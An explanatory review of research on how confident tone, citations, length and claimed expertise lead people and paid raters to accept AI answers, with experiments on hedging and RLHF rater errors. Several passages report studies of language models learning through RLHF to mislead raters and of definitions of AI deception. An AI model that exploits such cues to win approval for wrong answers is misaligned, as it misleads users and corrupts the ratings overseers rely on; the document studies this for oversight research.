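# How confidence, citations and claimed expertise sway people who check AI claims

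## What does a person checking an AI's claim have to go on?

People who use AI systems, and people whom AI companies pay to grade them, often have to decide whether to accept a claim they cannot easily confirm. Most such claims now come from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A checker is anyone who faces this decision, such as a member of the public, a paid rater, a lawyer, a peer reviewer or a doctor. Checkers may rely on cues, which are features of an answer or its source that suggest the answer is true but do not prove it. Examples include how sure the answer sounds, whether it cites sources and whether its author seems expert. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and AI safety study how strongly cues sway checkers, partly because companies train AI systems on checkers' verdicts.

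A paid rater with a history degree has ten minutes to grade an answer about whether a patient can safely take two drugs together. The answer is yes, without a hedge (wording that signals doubt, such as "I think"), followed by three references to medical journals. She takes in the tone and the references at a glance. She could also look up the articles, find the passages on these drugs and see whether they support the answer. But in ten minutes she might get through only one article, and she might not know whether its results hold for this patient.

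### Testing a claim and judging it by cues

Looking up the articles an answer cites, running a program and redoing a calculation are all tests of a claim, because they bring in evidence that doesn't depend on how the answer is worded. A rater who approves an answer because it sounds sure and has references is judging it by cues. Counting references would be a fair shortcut if an AI system gave them mostly when it was right. But a rater working outside her own field can't find out how often that holds without testing many answers.

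Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, use a cost-benefit model from behavioural economics to explain how people choose between doing a task alone, verifying the AI's answer and simply accepting it. In this model, people unconsciously weigh the time and effort each option takes against the better result or reward it may bring. An explanation from the AI therefore reduces blind acceptance only where it makes verifying worth the effort. The same would apply to references. Three journal articles would make checking easier for a pharmacist with library access, but hardly any easier for the history graduate.

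Mental capacity matters as well as time. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a review of research on how people rely on AI, that users may accept a model's output without checking it when a task demands more thought than they can give it. Paid raters face the same limits. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that raters with all the relevant information on screen can still, in effect, see only part of it if they lack time or care.

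An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows roughly how much people can check in a few minutes. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, and could see which answer a language model chose and its argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), too much for most people to read in three minutes. The checkers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They were wrong in 41% to 43% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

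Another ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs, with ten minutes for each and the means to run the code. Their verdicts were wrong 31% of the time. In a pilot, the programming checkers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs, whereas the benchmark that supplied the problems has an average of 34 tests for each. So even checkers who ran tests covered only a small part of what could go wrong. All these error rates concern models before the training that the study set out to examine. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the setup of that training. This criticism bears more on the study's claims about what training does than on these error rates.

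### Human verdicts in the oversight of AI

A user who approves a wrong answer may be the only person harmed, but a rater's mistake can affect other users because developers use ratings to shape the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. They then adjust the original model to score well with the reward model. Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a human with limited time rates it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers want correct outputs, but they collect human ratings and train on the reward model's scores, so any cue that sways raters can also earn reward.

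On the same study's programming task, different checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and with correctness at 0.49. This is a rough measure of the gap between approval and correctness. The checkers agreed with each other more than with the truth, as one would expect of people who write similar simple tests and overlook similar errors.

Proposals for catching deceptive AI also rely on human judgment. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs away from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have seen all the publicly available information on a question and had enough time to think it over. Suppose a person gives a claim a 30% chance of being true but would give it 70% under those conditions. A statement that lowers her estimate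 to 10% is deceptive, whatever the AI system "intended". Tarsney describes how evaluators could measure this by comparing people's beliefs before they read the AI's output, after they read it, and after they have studied and thought over all the public information.

The definition removes the ten-minute limit and gives the rater her journal articles, but it does not assume that she reasons well with them. If she read everything and still took an assured tone as proof, her belief would be the standard. Tarsney accepts this deliberately, since a stricter standard would let developers or regulators decide which beliefs are rational. He also concedes that the measurement is "not remotely realistic to do at scale" because a single model would take thousands of hours of human work. His proposal therefore uses other AI systems for much of the measurement.

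*Truthful AI* (2021) proposes standards of AI honesty under which evaluators decide whether an AI's statement is unacceptably likely to be false. The evaluators might be a small group of human experts, a large decentralised crowd or AI systems. According to the proposal, human evaluation stops working when a system understands a topic better than its evaluators and makes a claim they cannot verify. They must then either penalise the claim, which deprives users of the system's knowledge, or assume it is right, which lets the system lie freely.

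In 2021, *Truthful AI* treated questions that evaluators cannot settle as a problem for later, on the ground that expert groups still outperformed AI on almost all questions. But *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as matching humans, and sometimes outperforming them, in medical diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and detecting misinformation. As a fallback for questions they cannot settle, *Truthful AI* suggests that evaluators condemn overconfident statements and let suitably hedged ones pass. Evaluators would then be judging how sure an answer sounds, because they could not establish whether it was true.

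### Trust, reliance and false acceptance

Studies of people who check AI claims sometimes seem to contradict each other only because they measured different things. Trust is an attitude toward a source, which researchers usually measure with a rating scale. Reliance is what a person does, such as adopting the AI's answer or acting on it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, warns that using a measure of one to study the other risks confusing the two.

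Trust and reliance can differ in practice. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students rated human experts as the better source of knowledge but turned to AI more. One said of the AI, "It's terrible at math". Students used it anyway because it was available: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they show that a low trust score is compatible with heavy use. After reviewing 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the general point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on an AI when it is right and reject its answers when it is wrong. Finding that a confident tone raises trust scores by half a point would therefore not show whether it made anyone accept a wrong answer. Similarly, people may adopt an answer more because of a deadline than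 because they believe the source.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe the difficulties of measuring reliance. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's, but it also counts people who would have given that answer anyway. Some researchers therefore ask people for an answer first, then show them the AI's advice and record how often they switch to it. For numerical estimates they use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the AI's figure as a fraction of the gap between that figure and their first estimate. Someone who starts at 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5.

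These measures suit an AI that gives one label or one number. But a conversation with a chatbot may run over many turns and mix sound and unsound statements, and a user may accept the argument but reject the conclusion. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the answers and recording whether people open the sources. They acknowledge that the documented harms from relying on language models are mostly isolated cases, and attribute this partly to the lack of valid measures. That may be right, but a lack of measurements isn't evidence that the harm is widespread.

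Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. The false acceptance rate measures overreliance as the share of wrong claims that checkers accept. A rater who approves 18 of 40 wrong answers has a false acceptance rate of 45%.

Calibration is how closely an AI's expressed confidence, meaning how sure its answers sound, matches their accuracy. Of the claims that a well-calibrated system states with 80% confidence, 80% are right. A checker cannot tell from calibration alone which claims to doubt. A system that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70% sure" to every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a checker pick out the errors.

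### Telling right claims from wrong ones

A low false acceptance rate is easy to achieve, since a checker who rejects everything scores zero. What matters more for oversight is discrimination, the ability to separate right claims from wrong ones, as distinct from a general readiness to accept. Psychologists measure it with signal detection theory, which supposes that every claim leaves the checker with some impression of plausibility. Right claims tend to leave stronger impressions than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. The checker accepts whatever passes a certain threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that the two kinds of claim leave:

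d′ = z(acceptance rate for right claims) − z(acceptance rate for wrong claims)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. An acceptance rate of 50% gives 0, and one of 84% gives about 1. A checker who accepts both kinds of claim equally often has a d′ of zero. If she becomes stricter without getting better at telling the two kinds apart, both acceptance rates fall and d′ stays the same.

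Rates of exactly 0% or 100% need a correction because their z values are infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which used the formula on people guessing whether an online teammate was human, added 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. With this correction, a checker who accepts all 20 right claims has a rate of 20.5/21, or about 98%.

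An invented example shows why this matters for judging a remedy. A checker accepts 90% of right claims and 60% of wrong ones. After reading a warning that the AI makes mistakes, she accepts 80% of right claims and 45% of wrong ones. The last two columns give her total errors (wrong claims accepted plus right claims rejected) for two mixtures of right and wrong claims.

| | Accepts right claims | Accepts wrong claims | d′ | Errors per 100 claims if 50 are right | Errors per 100 claims if 77 are right |
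|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 90% | 60% | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | 35 | 21.5 |
| After the warning | 80% | 45% | 0.84 − (−0.13) = 0.97 | 32.5 | 25.8 |

After the warning, the checker accepts fewer of the AI's errors because she accepts fewer of its claims overall, right or wrong. Her d′ has barely changed and, if anything, has fallen slightly. The warning would still look like a success in a study that reported only her false acceptance rate, which has dropped by a quarter. Whether the warning helps depends on how often the AI is right. She makes slightly fewer mistakes after it when half the AI's claims are right, but more when 77% are.

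The 77% is the AI's average accuracy in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, which hold over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI in these studies gave a verdict or a probability, without the fluent prose and references of a chatbot. When people's first judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and in 20% of those where it was wrong. With these pooled rates, the formula gives a d′ of about 0.43, less than half that of the invented checker. People also kept their first judgement too often. Urging them to be more sceptical of the AI would have made them less accurate, since it was right in most of the disagreements.

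## Why do people take confidence and authority as evidence?

Long before chatbots existed, people judged one another by confidence and authority, and psychologists ran experiments on both habits. The results suggest when the habits are sensible, and so which of them a checker can safely apply to an AI's answers.

### The same article from a trusted or distrusted source

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale short articles on four topical questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each article named its source at the end, and different students saw different names on the same text. The submarine article was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which only 1% had. The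 students gave their opinions five days before reading, in what looked like an unrelated survey, then immediately after reading and again four weeks later.

For the 61 students who attended all three sessions, the researchers counted shifts toward an article's position and subtracted shifts away from it. The net change was 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The source's name affected whether students accepted the material, but they learned about as much from both kinds of source, scoring 84% on a factual quiz for trusted sources and 81.5% for distrusted ones.

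Every article in the study had a named source, so the study cannot show whether trusted names made the articles more persuasive or distrusted names made them less so. It also doesn't separate expertise from honesty, since students could have thought Oppenheimer both more expert and more honest than *Pravda*. The effect varied by topic. On submarines, the net change was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

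Four weeks later the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14% from the students' original opinions. Hovland and Weiss suggest that this "sleeper effect" occurs because readers gradually stop connecting a claim with its source, and so lose their reason for rejecting it.

### Two routes to persuasion

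People do not give the source the same weight in every situation. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording in favour of making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. The researchers varied three things:

- **Personal stakes:** the exam might begin the following year, or only in ten years, when these students would have left.
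- **Expertise:** the recording drew on a report by a national commission under a Princeton professor, or on one by a high-school class.
- **Arguments:** it gave eight strong arguments, such as statistics from other universities, or eight weak ones, such as the career of the author's friend.

The table gives the students' average attitude to the exam on a standardised scale, where a higher score is more favourable. Students who heard no recording scored −0.18.

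| | Expert source | High-school source |
|---|---|---|
| Exam next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Exam next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Exam in ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

On average across the rows, an expert source raised scores by about 0.1 among students who might have to take the exam and by 0.7 among those who would not. Strong arguments raised them by 1.1 and 0.3 respectively. Petty and colleagues distinguish two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think through the arguments, while on the peripheral route they go by a cue such as the speaker's expertise. They suspect that people are more likely to take the peripheral route when something lowers their motivation or ability to think about a message. The history graduate who rates an answer about drug interactions may care a lot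 about getting it right, but she lacks the knowledge to weigh the arguments.

The central route isn't a test of truth either. Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments because other students had responded to them with mostly favourable thoughts, so a false argument could have qualified if it were well made. Students also rated the author as more qualified after strong arguments (7.6 out of 11) than after weak ones (4.9). That gap was wider than the one between the professor's commission (6.8) and the high-school class (5.7).

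Chaiken (1980) found a similar pattern, in which the speaker's likability swayed less involved listeners and the number of arguments swayed more involved ones. Petty and colleagues object that people can count arguments without thinking about them, so even the involved listeners may have been following a cue. Someone who is impressed by three references without opening any of them is following a similar cue.

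### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Unlike expertise, which belongs to the speaker, confidence can change from one claim to the next. Researchers often study its influence with judge-advisor experiments, in which a "judge" can revise a first answer after hearing advice. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes a series of these experiments by Sniezek and Van Swol (2001), in which more confident advisors were more persuasive. The advisors expressed their natural confidence, which tended to match their accuracy, and they earned rewards when the judges were right, so judges had good reason to follow the confident ones. This design cannot show whether people would also follow confidence that was unrelated to accuracy.

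In three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was fairly well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Wake Forest University (2001) reported that two thirds of the participants would rather have hired the overconfident one. Students also tended to think he knew more and had made more correct calls. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that a more confident advisor is right more often and knows more.

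Another possible explanation is that students preferred the overconfident advisor because his forecasts were closer to the outcome on most stocks. Sah and colleagues point out that both advisors always predicted the same direction and were right about 18 of the 24 stocks. The overconfident advisor only made each forecast more extreme, for example by turning a 65% chance into 80%, so he was closer on the 18 correct calls. In a simplified case where one advisor always says 75% and the other always says 90%, the second is closer three times out of four, but his average squared error is larger (0.21 against 0.19) because his misses are much worse. A student who compared the two stock by stock could prefer him without taking confidence as a sign of knowledge, though this would not fully explain why students thought he knew more.

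Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested whether the heuristic helps people who share a goal in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*. They drew on Thomas and McFadyen's theory that speakers express confidence in proportion to what they know, and listeners give more weight to confident statements. When both want the same outcome, this lets the better-informed person's knowledge guide the decision even if neither can explain the evidence. Pulford and colleagues stress that the theory doesn't cover a used-car dealer who promises that a car is good for five more years, because dealer and customer want different things.

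Their first experiment put 56 students into pairs to identify a suspect from nine photographs. On the main trials, one partner had a police-style composite that closely resembled one of the photographs, and the other had a composite that resembled none of them. Partners could talk but not show each other their composites. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if they agreed on a wrong one and nothing if they disagreed. Pairs agreed on the face that matched the first partner's composite in 61% of trials. In a pilot study, people working alone with the composites that resembled none of the photographs had chosen that face only 7% of the time.

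A second experiment asked 82 students which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. Pairs agreed on the right shape in 86% of trials. The experiment with faces gives clearer evidence of influence, even though the effect looks stronger here, because people with weak evidence had already picked the right shape 53% of the time when working alone, about what guessing would produce. In a third experiment, 78 students did the shape task either face to face or by instant message, and the results hardly differed, so tone of voice and facial expression are not essential, at least when people judge shapes.

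Students with strong evidence were also the first to suggest an answer in 73% of trials, and those who suggested answers first tended to get their way, whether their evidence was strong or weak. But these experiments varied the evidence rather than the confidence. Some students may have persuaded their partners by describing what they saw, and the payments rewarded any agreement over disagreement.

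### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in 2010 that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which they called epistemic vigilance. People assess the source's competence and honesty, and compare the content with what they already believe. On this view, listeners start by trusting a confident speaker but can withdraw that trust.

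Experiments by Tenney and colleagues in 2007 and 2008 support this. As Sah and colleagues recount, participants read about fictional eyewitnesses, some of whom turned out to have made an error. The error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility, much more than a hesitant one's. Tenney's group concluded that people assume a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy until they see evidence of whether it does, and then judge by that evidence.

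These results seem to conflict with Price and Stone's, whose participants saw how the stocks turned out and still preferred the overconfident advisor. Sah and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how easily people could judge accuracy. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. A fictional advisor gave advice with an average confidence of either 95% or 30%, and was either right or wrong on the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight each time.

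Participants rated the advisor who was confident and wrong as the least credible, at 2.23, compared with 2.84 for one who was hesitant and wrong. Among accurate advisors, the confident one was rated higher, at 4.00 against 3.67. Participants moved their own estimates further toward accurate advisors than inaccurate ones, but the advisor's confidence made no significant difference. So overconfidence lowered the advisor's credibility without clearly reducing reliance on him beyond the effect of his errors.

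A second study, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the advisor was. Those who couldn't moved an average of 93% of the way toward a confident advisor's estimate and 60% of the way toward a hesitant one's. Whether the advice was right made no significant difference to how far they moved. Other participants could get feedback by giving up one lottery ticket per photograph, when a good estimate earned at most two. Confidence made them less likely to check the advisor's accuracy. Only 35% of those with a confident advisor ever got feedback, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one.

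According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers may rate moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. When advisors make several predictions, variation in their confidence is also a sign of expertise, so an advisor who is less confident on average can seem more expert if their confidence varies more from one prediction to the next.

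### How much should a confident tone count?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a cue should make to a belief. It works with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after hearing the tone = odds before × (chance of that tone if the claim is true ÷ chance of that tone if it is false)

If a source is right 80% of the time, the odds that one of its claims is true are 4 to 1 before the checker considers the tone. She thinks the source uses a confident tone for 80% of its true claims and 20% of its false ones, so a true claim is four times as likely as a false one to sound confident. A confident tone therefore raises the odds to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. If she is right about the source, 100 of its claims would divide as follows.

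| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| Hedged | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| All claims | 80 | 20 | 80% |

If the source instead uses the confident tone for everything, the tone is equally likely with true and false claims, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and a confident claim has an 80% chance of being true. A checker who still reads the tone as before expects six errors in 100 claims and gets 20. She also loses the hedges, which would have marked the claims that were wrong half the time. Slight variation in tone helps only a little. If the source sounded sure in 95% of its true claims and 85% of its false ones, a confident claim would have about an 82% chance of being true.

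Authority affects the odds the checker starts with, before she considers tone. If she takes the source for an expert and assumes it is right 90% of the time, she starts at 9 to 1. The confident tone then raises her odds to 36 to 1. Her two mistakes compound, bringing her to about 97% when the correct figure is still 80%.

### Assured prose on every subject

Treating confidence as evidence is reasonable when confidence tracks knowledge and speakers face consequences for being confidently wrong. Human speakers meet these conditions imperfectly. Van Zant (2021) discusses the possibility that advisors deliberately exaggerate their confidence in front of an audience, and notes that many researchers blame listeners who fail to hold advisors to account for how common overconfident advice is. Still, when a colleague speaks firmly about her own field and hesitates outside it, her confidence gives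 listeners some evidence of what she knows.

An AI system that sounds assured on every subject fails the first condition, however accurate it is on average, because its tone is the same whether a claim is right or wrong. Someone who reads many of its answers on different subjects might notice this and stop taking the tone into account, but a person with one answer has nothing to compare it with. Pulford's students could also learn from who suggested an answer first, but a chatbot user can't, because a chatbot normally answers whatever it is asked.

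It is less clear whether a company that sells an AI system shares its users' interests. The company benefits when the system's answers are right, but it may also benefit when users find them satisfying, right or not. The Conversation's *Confused about who to believe when information clashes* describes the confidence heuristic as leading people to the right answers if the confidence people express matches how sure they are and listeners respond in proportion. Even among people with common interests, this works only if those who are surer are also more likely to be right, since someone can be sincerely sure and wrong.

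A chatbot has no professional standing to lose, but errors can still damage a known product's reputation and lose its maker customers. This can happen only if users discover the errors. Someone who tests three claims from a source that is right 80% of the time has about an even chance (0.8³, or 51%) of finding no error, and the lottery-ticket experiment suggests that people test a confident source less. Users must also remember where a claim came from, and Hovland and Weiss's students seem to have done so less as the weeks passed.

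Even a well-earned reputation covers the product as a whole and, like good calibration, doesn't show a checker which claims to doubt.

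## Does a confident tone make people accept wrong AI answers?

People accept fewer AI answers, including fewer wrong ones, when the wording expresses doubt. Experiments since 2023 support this fairly well, but the evidence is much weaker that emphatic wording, such as "I'm certain it's...", makes people accept more answers than plain statements do. Many of the experiments changed the answers' length or content along with their tone, and some included no wrong answers.

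### Factual errors in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They varied the tone by putting an instruction before each request. One version read, "Respond authoritatively, assertively and persuasively, as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic". Another asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" answer, as if from someone unfamiliar with the topic. Paid annotators, who did not see these instructions, marked whether each answer contained a factual error and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then acted as the experts and checked 300 of the answers themselves.

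The table gives the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Instruction on tone | Annotators | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the annotators found fewer. Annotators marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented the request, such as a summary that changed a detail of the article. Annotators marked this fault in 8.5% of cautious answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found it in 14.6% and 19.3%.

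The instructions changed more than the tone, as cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. The researchers' check was small. Their percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the apparent rise in real errors could be chance. They also acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The annotators' percentages come from a larger set, about 300 answers per instruction before refusals were excluded. The annotators may have marked errors in a smaller share of assertive answers because those answers were more accurate, but the researchers' check found no sign of that.

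It is less clear whether the tone made annotators worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more willing to accept any answer. They marked more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. It looks like the tone changed how willing annotators were to accept answers in general. To settle the question, someone would need to count how often annotators and researchers marked the same answers, because the two overall rates can't show which errors the annotators missed.

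Another result from the same study suggests how tone could affect judgements about facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer that the model had written for a different request. Annotators correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression of an answer and let it guide how they judge each kind of error. An assertive tone may improve that impression. Separate groups of annotators rated the answers for assertiveness and overall quality, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68.

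### What people do when they see only the wording

Hiding an answer lets researchers vary its tone without changing its content. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people for national capitals that few would know. Participants saw only the first words of a reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. The researchers took these phrases from models available in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic, and chose to look it up about 90% of the time when the opening expressed doubt.

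Zhou and co-authors then developed this task into a method called *Rel-A.I.* (2024). People play a game in which they choose whether to rely on an AI that uses phrases real models often produce, and then they answer questions about the AI. The method measures reliance rather than trust, and it separates emphatic and doubtful phrases from intermediate ones such as "I believe it's...".

Hiding the answer isolates the effect of wording but probably also exaggerates it, because someone who sees only "I'm certain it's..." cannot notice that the answer looks odd or contradicts something they know. People also cannot accept a wrong answer in this version of the task, because they are not shown one.

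Zhou and colleagues therefore ran longer games in which Marvin gave complete answers. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking the answer up. They learned the result after each of 50 rounds. In one version, with 25 new participants, Marvin gave five emphatic wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, each naming the country's largest city other than the capital. Players accepted 73% of these but only 9% of the hedged answers, which in this version were also all wrong.

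This is the most direct comparison of wrong answers in different wording, but the players had good reason to follow the tone. In those first 20 rounds, 66% of the emphatic answers were right, so someone who accepted them all would have gained about a third of a point per answer. Players accepted 81% of emphatic answers, which implies that they accepted about 85% of the right ones and were a little better than chance at spotting the wrong ones. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to screen out people who weren't making an effort. Anyone who ignored the wording would have scored badly, so this step may have made the effect look larger.

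Marvin's wording matched its accuracy perfectly in the remaining 30 rounds, but the players who had seen the five confident errors made the right choice in only 86% of them. Another group had seen Marvin hedge five right answers early on, and they made the right choice in 98% of later rounds. So a few confident errors seem to have made Marvin's wording less useful to people even after it became reliable.

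### Plain statements and "medium" confidence

Participants who saw only the opening words relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", nearly 90% of the time. They relied on emphatic openings, such as "I'm certain", at about the same rate. People seem to take the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty.

Models rarely hedged unless someone asked them to. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models exam questions without asking about certainty, at most about 5% of the answers expressed any confidence or doubt. Users of those models would mostly have seen plain statements and, if they behaved like the participants, would have relied on most of them.

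In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) state that people rely even more on plain answers than on emphatic ones. They credit this finding to *Rel-A.I.*, although *Rel-A.I.* left out plain statements on the grounds that people rarely override them. But they also cite their own results from 135 bilingual participants who did the same kind of task. The two sets of results differ on whether people rely slightly more on plain wording than on emphatic wording, or equally on both. In both sets, hedging a plain statement lowers reliance, while adding emphasis does not raise it.

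A preregistered experiment, whose designers recorded their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, gives similar results for changes in belief. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed each of 304 people in the United States 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. Participants used a slider to rate how likely each claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with each opinion. They then read an AI's reply and could move the slider again. The researchers had a language model rewrite its replies with hedges ("It is not clear") or emphatic phrases ("Undoubtedly"), without changing the content.

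On a 100-point scale, participants' beliefs moved toward the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged replies, 15.6 after plain replies (neither hedged nor emphatic), and 13.2 after emphatic ones. The odds of participants changing sides, for example from "true" to "false", were about twice as high after plain replies as after hedged ones. Emphatic replies did not differ significantly from hedged ones on this measure.

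Wu and colleagues describe this as an advantage for "medium confidence" and suggest that overconfidence may make an AI less persuasive. But their medium replies were plain statements, the kind that people in the reliance experiments had treated as certain. The statistical tests compared plain and emphatic replies with hedged ones but not with each other, so they show that hedging weakened the replies but not that emphasis did.

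In this experiment, the AI's replies to factual claims were always right, so the results cannot show whether a confident tone makes people accept errors. Participants moved away from the AI's position more often after hedged replies (22.7% of cases) than after plain ones (17.6%). On the factual claims, moving away from the AI's position meant moving away from the truth.

Other research uses "medium" to mean mild doubt. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee (2025) in which people trusted an AI more when it expressed an appropriate degree of uncertainty than when it expressed little confidence or too much, though this finding is about trust rather than reliance. In Zhou and colleagues' task, participants varied widely in whether they relied on answers with intermediate phrases, so when a model says "I believe it's...", some people look up the answer and others accept it.

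### Length, detail and fluency

Length can also make an answer seem more convincing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied tone and length separately. It used multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. Each answer came in nine versions, which combined one of three confidence wordings ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34. The 179 participants each saw 40 questions, with one version of the answer per question, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

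Both features strongly affected participants' estimates, which were higher when the model said it was sure and when its explanation was longer. The extra length didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the analysis suggested there was no real difference.

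The researchers conclude that people processed the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. They may be right, but longer explanations also contained more reasons, and a participant who read them all and found them persuasive would have given the same estimates. Tone has a similar problem, since some of the "not sure" explanations also argued against the answer. The versions with no explanation avoid both problems, because "I am sure that the answer is [A]" and "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" differ only in the confidence they express.

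Another 122 people saw the models' default explanations, written without any instruction about tone. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their estimates were off by an average of about 29 percentage points, mostly because they were too high. The choice of questions probably explains part of this. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and someone who expected their usual accuracy would have guessed too high.

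Participants were poor at picking out the errors, with an AUC of about 0.6 for all three models, and the choice of questions does not explain this. The models' internal probabilities, which reflect the weight each model gave its answer over the alternatives, separated right from wrong answers much better, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore indicated which answers to doubt, but the default explanations did not convey this. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the answers.

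For the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the AI's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. They did not know enough to benefit from their doubts. A hedge helps a checker only if she has a better option than accepting the answer, such as looking it up, which the trivia games allowed but this experiment did not.

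Detail is harder to separate from length. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, detailed replies contained at least two citations, two facts and two statistics, while brief ones had one citation, one fact and at most one statistic. Greater detail more than doubled the odds that participants changed sides, which was at least as large an effect as removing the hedges. But the facts, the number of references or just the length of the reply may explain this. It is also reasonable to change one's mind after reading more evidence, particularly when the evidence is correct, as it was for the factual claims.

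Technical language did not seem to hide errors in the way that assertiveness did. Hosking and colleagues also told the models to use either long words and technical terms or the kind of language one would use with a child. Annotators found factual errors at similar rates in the complex answers (4.4%) and the simple ones (5.1%). Among the answers that the researchers checked, the error rate was somewhat lower for the complex ones (18.6%) than for the simple ones (25.0%).

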